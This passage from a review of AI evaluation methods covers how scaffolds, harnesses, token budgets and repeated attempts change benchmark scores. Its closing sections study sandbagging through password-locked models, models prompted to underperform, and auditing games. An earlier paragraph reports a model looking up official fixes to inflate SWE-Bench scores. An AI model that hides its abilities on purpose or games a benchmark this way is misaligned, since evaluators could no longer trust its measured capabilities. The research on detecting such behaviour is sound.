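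Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. The three Claude models fit this prediction on Level 1, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not on Level 2, where they were 26, 22 and 28. Starace concluded that elicitation gaps will not necessarily shrink as models improve. He also expected planning to help most on questions with attached documents, but found no reliable evidence that it did. This was a weak test, because there were only 16 such questions and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the Level 2 ones correctly with ReAct.

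On Level 2, ReAct runs also made more tool calls, averaging 22 compared with about 9 for the three-role scaffold and 6 for the planner and executor. When a tool call went wrong, 38% of ReAct runs still reached the right answer, compared with 57% of three-role runs and 51% of planner-and-executor runs. Starace suggests that a rater may catch such errors and that a written plan may stay intact despite them, but he did not test either explanation.

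### What the 28 points include

During the experiment, Anthropic's web-fetching service began returning an error code that the company's software library did not recognise, which ended 314 runs early. All of these runs used Claude models in the two scaffolds with planners. ReAct used a different browsing tool and had no such failures.

Opus made 258 attempts at Level 2 with the three-role scaffold. It got 180 right, and the fault ended 43. Its accuracy was 70% (180/258) if those 43 count as wrong and 84% (180/215) if they are excluded. With ReAct it scored 56% either way, so excluding the broken runs widens the gap between the two scaffolds from 14 points to 28. On Level 1, excluding them narrowed the differences between scaffolds. ReAct was 13 points ahead of planning first when broken runs counted as wrong, but Opus's best and worst scaffolds were only 3 points apart when those runs were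 excluded.

Starace treats the figures without the broken runs as the corrected ones, which assumes those runs would have gone about as well as the rest. But the fault arose after the software had cleared earlier web addresses from the model's history, which happens in long runs. Difficult questions tend to produce long runs, so the broken runs may have been harder than average. The gap could be anywhere from 14 points, if Opus would have failed all 43 broken runs, to 31 points, if it would have succeeded in all of them.

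A bigger doubt is that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Starace accepts that comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools, and that only the other two scaffolds differ purely in structure. Between those two, accuracy on Level 2 differed by 1 point for Opus, 3 for Sonnet, 4 for GPT-5.5, 11 for Gemini and 26 for Haiku. Much of Opus's 28 points may therefore have come from better access to the web. Within the Claude family, the difference between these two scaffolds does shrink as the models get more capable, so Starace's rejected prediction might have fared better if all three scaffolds had shared the same tools.

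Starace also left the models' reasoning mode off to save money, contrary to his plan. A planning phase makes a model reason before it acts, so it may make less difference to a model that already does so. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete, and all of the incomplete ones used Claude models. The study is good evidence that changing the scaffold and tools together can move a recent model's score by tens of points, but much weaker evidence about which part of the scaffold is responsible.

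### The case for mandatory disclosure

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite even larger gaps from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs different models in the same scaffolds. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a programming scaffold, and 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% in SWE-Agent and 12% in the general-purpose scaffold, where o4-mini's score was also lower, by nearly 48 percentage points.

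Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among leading models of similar ability, the choice of scaffold often affects scores more than the choice of model. Six leading models run in the same scaffold scored within 4.9 points of one another on SWE-bench Pro. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code, its developer's own scaffold. A 3-point lead that a company reports over a competitor may therefore come from a better scaffold. They conclude that scores on such tasks are valid for comparing models only if the testers disclose the scaffold and either run every model in one scaffold or run every model in several and report how much each factor contributed.

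They reject the usual alternatives. They think adding more benchmarks will not average out the effect, because each benchmark has its own undisclosed scaffold. A single shared scaffold allows models to be ranked without differences in scaffold, but its design may suit some models better than others, so the ranking holds only for that scaffold.

The argument for disclosure is convincing even if scaffolds matter less than models, since readers need to know the scaffold to interpret a difference of any size. The evidence for the stronger claim, that scaffolds matter more than models, is selective. Six models picked from the top of a leaderboard are bound to have similar scores, and the 9.5 points come from a single model. Zhang and colleagues say an experiment would refute their claim if it ran every model in every scaffold and found that the choice of model made more difference on average.

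### Smaller and reversed effects

Wang and colleagues ran such an experiment on 107 medical tasks, ranging from clinical calculations to resolving insurance denials in a web browser. They ran five open models in five scaffolds, three times each. The choice of model explained 58% of the variation in scores, while the scaffold and how well it suited the model together explained about a quarter. Across the five models, changing the model affected scores more than changing the scaffold in all four kinds of task. Among Wang and colleagues' three main models, the scaffold mattered more in one kind, finding facts in long patient histories. The overall result counts against the stronger claim, though Zhang and colleagues limit that claim to leading models of similar ability, and the models tested here had between 26 and 120 billion parameters.

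An average can also hide a total failure. GPT-OSS-120B completed 26% of the browser tasks in Claude Code but none in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. On clinical calculations, it scored between 12% and 16% in all five scaffolds.

For calculations and patient histories, Wang and colleagues measured how often a model delivered an answer separately from how good its answers were. On questions that a model answered in every scaffold, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points between scaffolds. The share of tasks on which it delivered any answer differed by as much as 54 points. In 50 of 96 calculation runs with one scaffold, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was still working when the one-hour limit expired. Most of the scaffold effect here resembles the unreadable answers of the previous section, because tasks are counted as failures although no one observed the model answering them incorrectly.

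Wang and colleagues also built a scaffold with parts that they could switch off one at a time. Without the part that summarises old history, the history became too long for the prompt in 67 of Qwen's 72 browser runs, and Qwen's success rate fell from 44% to 5%. Removing the planning tool cut GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on the same tasks from 18% to zero but did not clearly change Qwen's. When the researchers hid the tools behind a search function, the models found the right tool and then called it by name, which the scaffold rejected because it required a special command. This unfamiliar format has nothing to do with medicine, but on calculations it made Qwen use three times as many tokens for the same score.

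*From Evidence to Action* (2026), by Lin, Cao and colleagues, reports smaller effects on 656 cases that test careful tool use, such as checking that a charge is a duplicate before refunding it. Five models were each tested in both a scaffold associated with their own model family and a shared ReAct scaffold.

| Model | Own scaffold | Shared scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.2% | 63.4% | +3.8 |
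| Qwen3.8-Flash | 66.0% | 63.9% | +2.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.4% | 61.0% | +4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.0% | 57.5% | +5.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.7% | 41.0% | −3.3 |

Four models did slightly better in their developer's scaffold than in the shared one, but GLM-5.2 did worse, so a model does not always do best in its developer's scaffold. The shared scaffold here was competent and had the same task tools. The gaps of 30 points and more come from comparisons in which one scaffold lacked, or may have lacked, something the task needed.

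### Whether rankings survive

If every model lost the same amount in a poor scaffold, scores would be too low but comparisons between models would still hold. The leaderboard figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 happen to fit this pattern, since both lost 34 points and Claude stayed 22 points ahead. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but left the models' ranking stable.

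In other experiments, however, changing the scaffold changed how the models ranked. Zhang and colleagues report that adding one search assistant to a scaffold reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 led by only 1.2 points in the developers' scaffolds, and Qwen3.8-Flash led by only 0.5 points in the shared one. In Starace's Level 2 results, GPT-5.5 scored highest with ReAct, Opus with the three roles, and Gemini with planning first.

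A new scaffold can reverse the ranking of two models if it helps the lower-scoring one enough. With ReAct, GPT-5.5 scored more than 20 points higher than Opus. The three-role scaffold raised GPT-5.5's score by about 2 points and Opus's by 28, which put Opus 6 points ahead. This reversal appears only when the scoring excludes the runs broken by the software fault. If those runs count as wrong, GPT-5.5 beats Opus in every scaffold, and only GPT-5.5 and Gemini swap places at the top. Sonnet and Haiku come fourth and fifth under both scoring methods.

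These findings are compatible because the overall order of 70 configurations of very different strength can be stable even if closely ranked ones often swap places. A ranking from one scaffold is reasonable evidence that Opus is more capable than Haiku, but poor evidence about which of the top three models is best, which is usually what buyers and journalists want to know.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

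ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with its Provider Adapter harness.

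The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. On the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets long. Each headline figure is the best of six results, one for each reasoning-effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
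| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. On the Standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why.

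ARC Prize regards the two scores as measuring different things. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It provides all the information a model needs but leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize will publish both scores from now on, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the two harnesses. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence.

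In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI examined why its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on the leaderboard with the Standard harness. It found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work the game out afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing a sixth as much output. OpenAI trains its models to work with these features and uses them in its products, and it recommends that testers use them too.

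OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, since its own model had done badly and it sells the service it recommends, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the factual part. The Provider Adapter supplies no rules, hints or solutions, so Astra must have been able to work out the games, and the Standard score greatly underestimates that ability. The adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer, because a person playing the games remembers their reasoning from one move to the next. Whether 62.7% is too low depends on what the score is meant to show. The need to write good notes is an auxiliary demand if the question is whether a model can learn a new game, but it is part of the test if, as ARC Prize claims, a general intelligence should cope with a minimal interface.

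Every model tested on the Standard harness ran under the same conditions, which made the scores comparable but did not prevent the underestimate. Comparing scores from different harnesses is worse still. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol and can be attributed to the model because the harness was the same.

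### When the scaffold does the work

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built maze solvers and planners for individual games. Because the human testers had no such tools, ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. But Astra wrote the solvers itself, so the results are easier to credit to the model than if someone else had written them.

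In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The test had 3,900 questions from four benchmarks about what people in a story know, believe or want. Each strong model received 195 solved examples and could revise its scaffold any number of times before the researchers ran it on the full test. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% on its own and 91.2% with the best scaffold, which was written by GPT-5.5.

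Qian and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to recovering competence that GPT-5.4-mini already had but did not use reliably. Their records make this doubtful for the best scaffolds. Some builders had noticed regularities in the questions and written programs that answered them without calling GPT-5.4-mini. In the 91.2% run, code answered 86% of the questions, so GPT-5.4-mini contributed at most 14 points of that score and possibly only about 5. A scaffold by Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.9% with code answering every question, so its score does not measure GPT-5.4-mini's ability.

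Their main argument that scaffolds recover competence the model already had is that scaffolds helped most where the model had the most room to improve. But code that ignores the model produces the same pattern. If the code gets a fraction *q* of the questions right regardless of the model's ability, the gain over a baseline score *b* is *q* − *b*, which is larger when *b* is lower.

Testing GPT-5.4-mini without a scaffold probably hid some of its competence. On one of the four benchmarks, where each question has two options, it scored 41%, clearly below the 50% that guessing would give. Something other than ignorance must have lowered that score. The cause may have been unreadable answers, for example, or confusion between "most likely" and "least likely", and the builders' scaffolds often dealt with both problems. Scaffolds could also lower scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger model, scored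 98% on another of the benchmarks without a scaffold, but 96% on average with the added rules and prompts.

GPT-5.4-mini also wrote scaffolds for itself, which raised its average to between 66% and 71%. This improvement is easier to attribute to the model itself because no stronger model was involved, although GPT-5.4-mini did learn from the 195 solved examples.

A tester can check whether a score comes from the scaffold or the model by running the same scaffold with a much weaker model, or with one that guesses. If the score hardly changes, the scaffold supplied the ability. Any model placed in the Opus-built scaffold would score 87.9%. By contrast, Starace's three-role scaffold contains no knowledge of the questions, and with it Opus reached 84% on Level 2 while Haiku reached only 51%, so most of the performance depended on the model.

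The source of the ability matters less to a regulator concerned with misuse, because someone who wants to do harm with a cheap model can also ask a stronger one to write the scaffold. The danger comes from the combination. Evaluators should name both models when they report the result, because the cheap model might be harmless without that scaffold.

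## Experiments on computing budget and number of attempts

A capable model in a good scaffold still fails if the tester stops it before it finishes. Testers limit how much a model may write, how many steps it may take and how long it may run, partly to control costs and partly to treat every model alike.

The first well-known case was chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022. Prompting models to write out intermediate steps before answering improved their results on arithmetic and other reasoning problems. Current reasoning models write such steps unprompted, and testers can often cap the number of reasoning tokens. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that problems that take people ten times as long require about fifteen times as many reasoning tokens, so a cap that is more than enough for easy questions may be too low for hard ones.

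Models that work in a scaffold face further limits. A long task can fill the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The scaffold may also stop the model after a fixed number of turns or a set time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that published tests on SWE-Bench Pro allow 50 to 250 turns. TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer, has time limits from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes.

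These limits used to affect results less. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that the performance of many older models had levelled off quickly as the budget grew. These models lost track of their progress and recovered badly from mistakes, so a bigger budget mostly just added cost. But AISI found that since November 2025 the newest models had been able to make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget on cybersecurity tasks.

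### The AI Security Institute's study

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, then looked beyond cybersecurity. In their main experiment, they gave six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, tasks from five benchmarks. They added AISI's existing data from two cybersecurity benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. The newest model dates from April 2026.

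They raised the token budget to between 5 and 100 million tokens per run, which they describe as one to three orders of magnitude above the usual. When the context exceeded 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model itself, a technique called context compaction. In the main experiment, the model could submit up to 999 answers per run. To prevent pointless loops, the software ended a run once another language model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent.

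Each of the six models attempted each task ten times. In five of the runs, the model received feedback after every submission on whether the answer was right, and the run ended at the first fully correct one. In the other five, it received only the message "Your answer has been saved" and the run continued.

The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, when the budget rises from the highest level that published tests usually allow to the highest in the study. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions from many subjects, and HealthBench consists of medical conversations marked against doctors' criteria. In capture-the-flag tasks, the model breaks into a system to find hidden text. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

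| Benchmark | Usual maximum (tokens) | Maximum in the study | Average gain | Models still improving at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 2 of 6 with feedback, 1 of 6 without |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | mostly the newer ones |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6 of 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | some, with no clear pattern |
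| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | none |
| Capture-the-flag | – | 50 million | – | 10 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | – | 100 million | – | 3 of 5 |

Extra tokens help on TerminalBench more than the 1.3-point gain suggests, because the budget in that row grows only 1.4 times. Per tenfold increase in budget, scores rise by about 12 points on FrontierMath, 9 on TerminalBench, 6 on Humanity's Last Exam, 1 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 on HealthBench. The 7.3 million tokens also correspond to TerminalBench's longest time limit, and most of its tasks have a much shorter one. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later article on the same research, starts from 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks by 10 million. Extra tokens therefore barely raise SWE-Bench Pro scores only beyond 16 million, and HealthBench is the one benchmark where they barely help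 at any budget above the usual one.

The FrontierMath figure is less certain than the others. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so 11.7 points amounts to one or two problems. These problems are also public, and the newer models may have been trained on them.

The curves levelled off at different points. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, whereas on Humanity's Last Exam none stopped improving before the usual 64,000. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early and the later ones generally kept improving. On The Last Ones, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps.

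AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar contrast within cybersecurity. On Cybench, a set of attack exercises, models used a larger budget to run more commands and recover from errors, and they succeeded more often. On BOTS v1, which tests defenders, they often kept searching after missing the key piece of evidence, and runs that cost more did not reliably score higher. For HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues leave open whether the models lacked medical knowledge or whether the scaffold or automated marking lowered their scores.

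### Reading a curve of success against tokens

The curves in the study show, for every budget, the share of runs that had produced a right answer by that point. If run *i* first reaches its best score $s_i$ after $\kappa_i$ tokens, the height of the curve at budget *t* is

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t),$$

where the last factor is 1 if the run got there within *t* tokens and 0 if it did not. Suppose a model makes five runs. Three give a right answer, after 400,000, 3 million and 20 million tokens, and two never do. The curve stands at 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 30 million. A tester who allowed only 1 million would have published 20% for the same model.

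Plots of success rate against token budget usually have a logarithmic token axis. On its cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. This appears as a straight line on such a plot, but equal gains require ever more tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time at 50 million. If that trend continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

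If the score is still rising where the curve ends, it gives only a lower limit on what the model can do. A curve that levels off is harder to interpret, because something other than ability may have stopped the runs. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, between 92% and 100% of the runs without feedback ended because the model had begun to repeat its answer, with most of the token budget unused. A scaffold that pushed the model towards new ideas might have used the remaining tokens productively.

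The curve also cannot fall, because a run that reaches a right answer keeps the credit even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then made it worse, and there was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

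### Why newer models may lose more

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that fixed budgets can increasingly understate what newer models can do. The evidence is good for the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to succeed. On the other three benchmarks for which the study made this comparison, a model's age made little difference to the gain. Newer models tended to start succeeding at lower budgets on all six, so a test with a small budget still measures part of their progress.

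The effect may be largest in estimates of time horizon, the measure that METR used for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI finds that the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which newer models are beginning to solve. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, at an 80% success rate, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For frontier models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

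The last two figures are less certain than the direction of the effect. AISI had earlier said that the longest task in this set was 12 hours long, so the tasks cannot measure a horizon of 14 hours. Two of the strongest models had also solved nearly all the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, which made their horizons very uncertain even at that budget.

### From a 10% chance to a 41% score

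Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.1)^k,$$

which gives 41% for five attempts and 88% for twenty. The model is no better at the task than before. If somebody can recognise the right answer, 41% is a fair description of what five attempts will deliver. If nobody can, the user has five answers and no way to choose between them, and picking one at random succeeds 10% of the time.

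Pass@*k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses it to find the limits of a model's reasoning, since an average shows only typical performance, but concedes that faulty reasoning sometimes produces the right number. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, consider this a serious flaw in pass@*k* when *k* is large and the answers are numbers. They prefer to count the problems that a model solves in at least a stated share of its attempts, because a model that guesses does much worse on that measure.

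McFadyen and colleagues take a similar precaution, counting a task as "unlocked" only if the model succeeds in at least two of the five runs. A model with a 10% chance of success per run would meet this requirement 8% of the time, compared with 41% if one success were enough. But a run can contain many submissions, so some successes may still be lucky.

Critics can therefore object that a test with unlimited submissions and a verdict after each one measures search aided by an answer checker. With four options, any model will find the right one by the fourth try. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason, but a model can also work through plausible answers to an open question. To answer the objection, they also ran the models without feedback. The table shows how many percentage points the models gained between their first submission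 and the end of the run.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, most of the gain from repeated submissions depended on telling the models whether their answers were correct. Success rose from about 24% on the first submission to about 50% with this feedback, but only to about 33% without it. On the other four benchmarks, at least two-thirds of the gain remained without feedback. Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

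But the reply covers only half of the objection. In the runs without feedback, the tester still compared every submission with the key and gave credit if any of them was right. This raised scores on most benchmarks, as the lower results for first and last submissions show. McFadyen and colleagues report that their findings about longer and repeated runs held under all three scoring rules, and that in a small pilot another language model could often pick out a good submission. Comparing every submission with the key is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect of a larger budget, but it does affect the height of the curves.

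Whether a test should include a checker depends on the use the tester has in mind. A programmer can run tests on each attempted repair, and an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but a patient with a medical question has no similar way to check an answer.

### One long run or ten short ones

A tester can also divide a fixed budget among several independent runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full budget with ten runs at a tenth of it, again giving credit if any run succeeded. On average, the ten short runs scored higher on all five benchmarks, by 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, 6 on TerminalBench, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam and 28 on HealthBench. The advantage tended to be smaller for newer models, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with one long run.

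The HealthBench figure is probably too high. A run counted as a success if it scored above 0.38, and the automated judge's marks differed from those of two stronger judges with a standard deviation of 0.24. Taking the best of ten attempts favours responses that the judge marked too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but that applies to an average rather than a best score. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, a response that deserved 0.30 would pass more than a third of the time, and at least one of ten such responses would almost certainly pass. The judge's errors tended to fall on the same questions, which reduces this effect without removing it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the judge wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers, so the 19 points there are more reliable.

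### When more room makes a model worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which models become less accurate when they reason for longer. In one, the prompt states that someone has an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. With five distractions in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer. The DeepSeek result comes from sorting the model's own answers by length, and a model may write more when it is already getting a question wrong, so the length need not have caused the errors. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on ordinary arithmetic tests.

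Evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) found that more reasoning failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, but these include cases where accuracy stayed the same. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 TerminalBench tasks at high reasoning effort and 73 at the next level up, where it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before. However, Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per level, and when they repeated runs on another benchmark, such losses were about as common as would be expected by chance.

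*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports a clearer decline in one model. High effort raised the scores of five models by 3 to 6 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 4. Some tasks had a problem in the shared files that nobody had asked the model to deal with. On 28 of these, Kimi passed 52% of runs at the default setting and 27% at high effort. At high effort it wrote more but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, so it read less of the material that contained the problem.

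More effort can also raise a score by leading a model to copy more solutions, which explains part of the rise on the original SWE-Bench Pro. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the official repair in the project's history on 16% of that benchmark's tasks at low effort and 75% at very high effort. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at very high effort fell from 77% to 59%.

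### The cost of large budgets

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Five runs of each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks would therefore cost about $3,550 per model. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs and left out one combination of model and benchmark because they expected it to cost $20,000.

AISI suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high at small budgets because few runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is useful for estimating what a job will cost, but it may be too low for finding the most a model can do, since about 8% of AISI's tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens before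 any run solved them.

Sun and colleagues propose starting at the lowest effort and moving up only after a check shows the answer is wrong. This method did at least as well as the highest fixed effort for every model and benchmark they tried, and it cost less for most of the commercial models. But it gives the model several attempts and requires a reliable checker, so its scores are not comparable with scores from a single attempt.

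## Experiments in which the tester knows the hidden ability

When McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget, several models were still improving at the highest budget they tried. Tests with smaller budgets had clearly underestimated what these models could do, but without an independent measure of their ability, nobody could say how much the test with the largest budget still underestimated it.

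Some researchers get around this by hiding an ability themselves. They train a model to do a task well if the prompt contains a password and badly if it does not. The password carries no information about the task, so the difference between the two scores reflects ability that the model has but does not normally show. The researchers then test the model without the password and see how much of the difference other methods recover. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, express this as

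$$R=\frac{A_e-A_l}{A_u-A_l},$$

where $A_l$ is accuracy without the password, $A_u$ accuracy with it, and $A_e$ accuracy after the tester has tried to bring out the ability. If a model scores 20% without the password, 60% with it and 50% after elicitation, the tester has recovered 75% of what was hidden.

### The first password experiments

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to study fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, unlike a demonstration in the prompt. They locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Without the password, the models imitated much weaker ones.

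Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because its single-letter answers give a model less to learn from than full solutions do. Training a model on one branch of mathematics also restored its performance on the other branches.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, which often got the answers wrong, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. They think their result weakens the conclusions such a test can support.

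The experiments also included reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. The model produces its own answers, and training rewards the right ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that there were few right answers to reward.

### Prompting compared with further training

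*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning, prompting and activation steering, in which the tester alters the numbers inside a network as it processes a prompt. It used ordinary password-locked models and a new type designed to be harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the actual ability of both types, while steering failed. In code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the harder type. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

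In a later study of the same two types, fine-tuning did not always do better than demonstrations in the prompt. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, locked two versions of a Mistral model. On the ordinary type, five demonstrations brought accuracy to 58% and 51%, while standard fine-tuning on a small sample reached at most 39% and 21%. On the harder type, the demonstrations brought accuracy to only 27% and 28%, while fine-tuning reached as much as 58% and 34%. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points in one case. The sample may have been too small, since Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of examples for multiple-choice questions.

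Niyigaba and colleagues also tested models that had not been retrained. The prompt gave each model an incentive to answer badly and told it to do so. Such deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. The table shows accuracy on MMLU with this prompt alone, with five correctly solved examples added to the prompt, and after an efficient form of fine-tuning on four examples.

| Model | Told to underperform | With five examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning on four examples |
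|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 73% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 51% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 20% | 74% |
| Mistral 24B | 24% | 16% | 65% |

The examples restored Qwen's performance, barely helped GPT-OSS and Llama, and made Mistral worse. A tester who gave all four models this prompt would have put Qwen more than 50 points ahead of Llama, although Llama did better after fine-tuning. The table shows that the same examples can remove one model's restriction and leave another's in place. It is a poor guide to how often examples clear up a misunderstanding in ordinary tests, because those tests do not tell the model to fail.

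Llama's 17% is below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. A model can score that low by recognising right answers and avoiding them, though unreadable answers can have the same effect. A model that sandbags more skilfully would not score below chance.

### Testers who did not know what was hidden

In *The Elicitation Game*, the researchers knew which models had a hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the test more realistic by dividing researchers into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which concealed abilities, and the other had to work out which models were concealing them.

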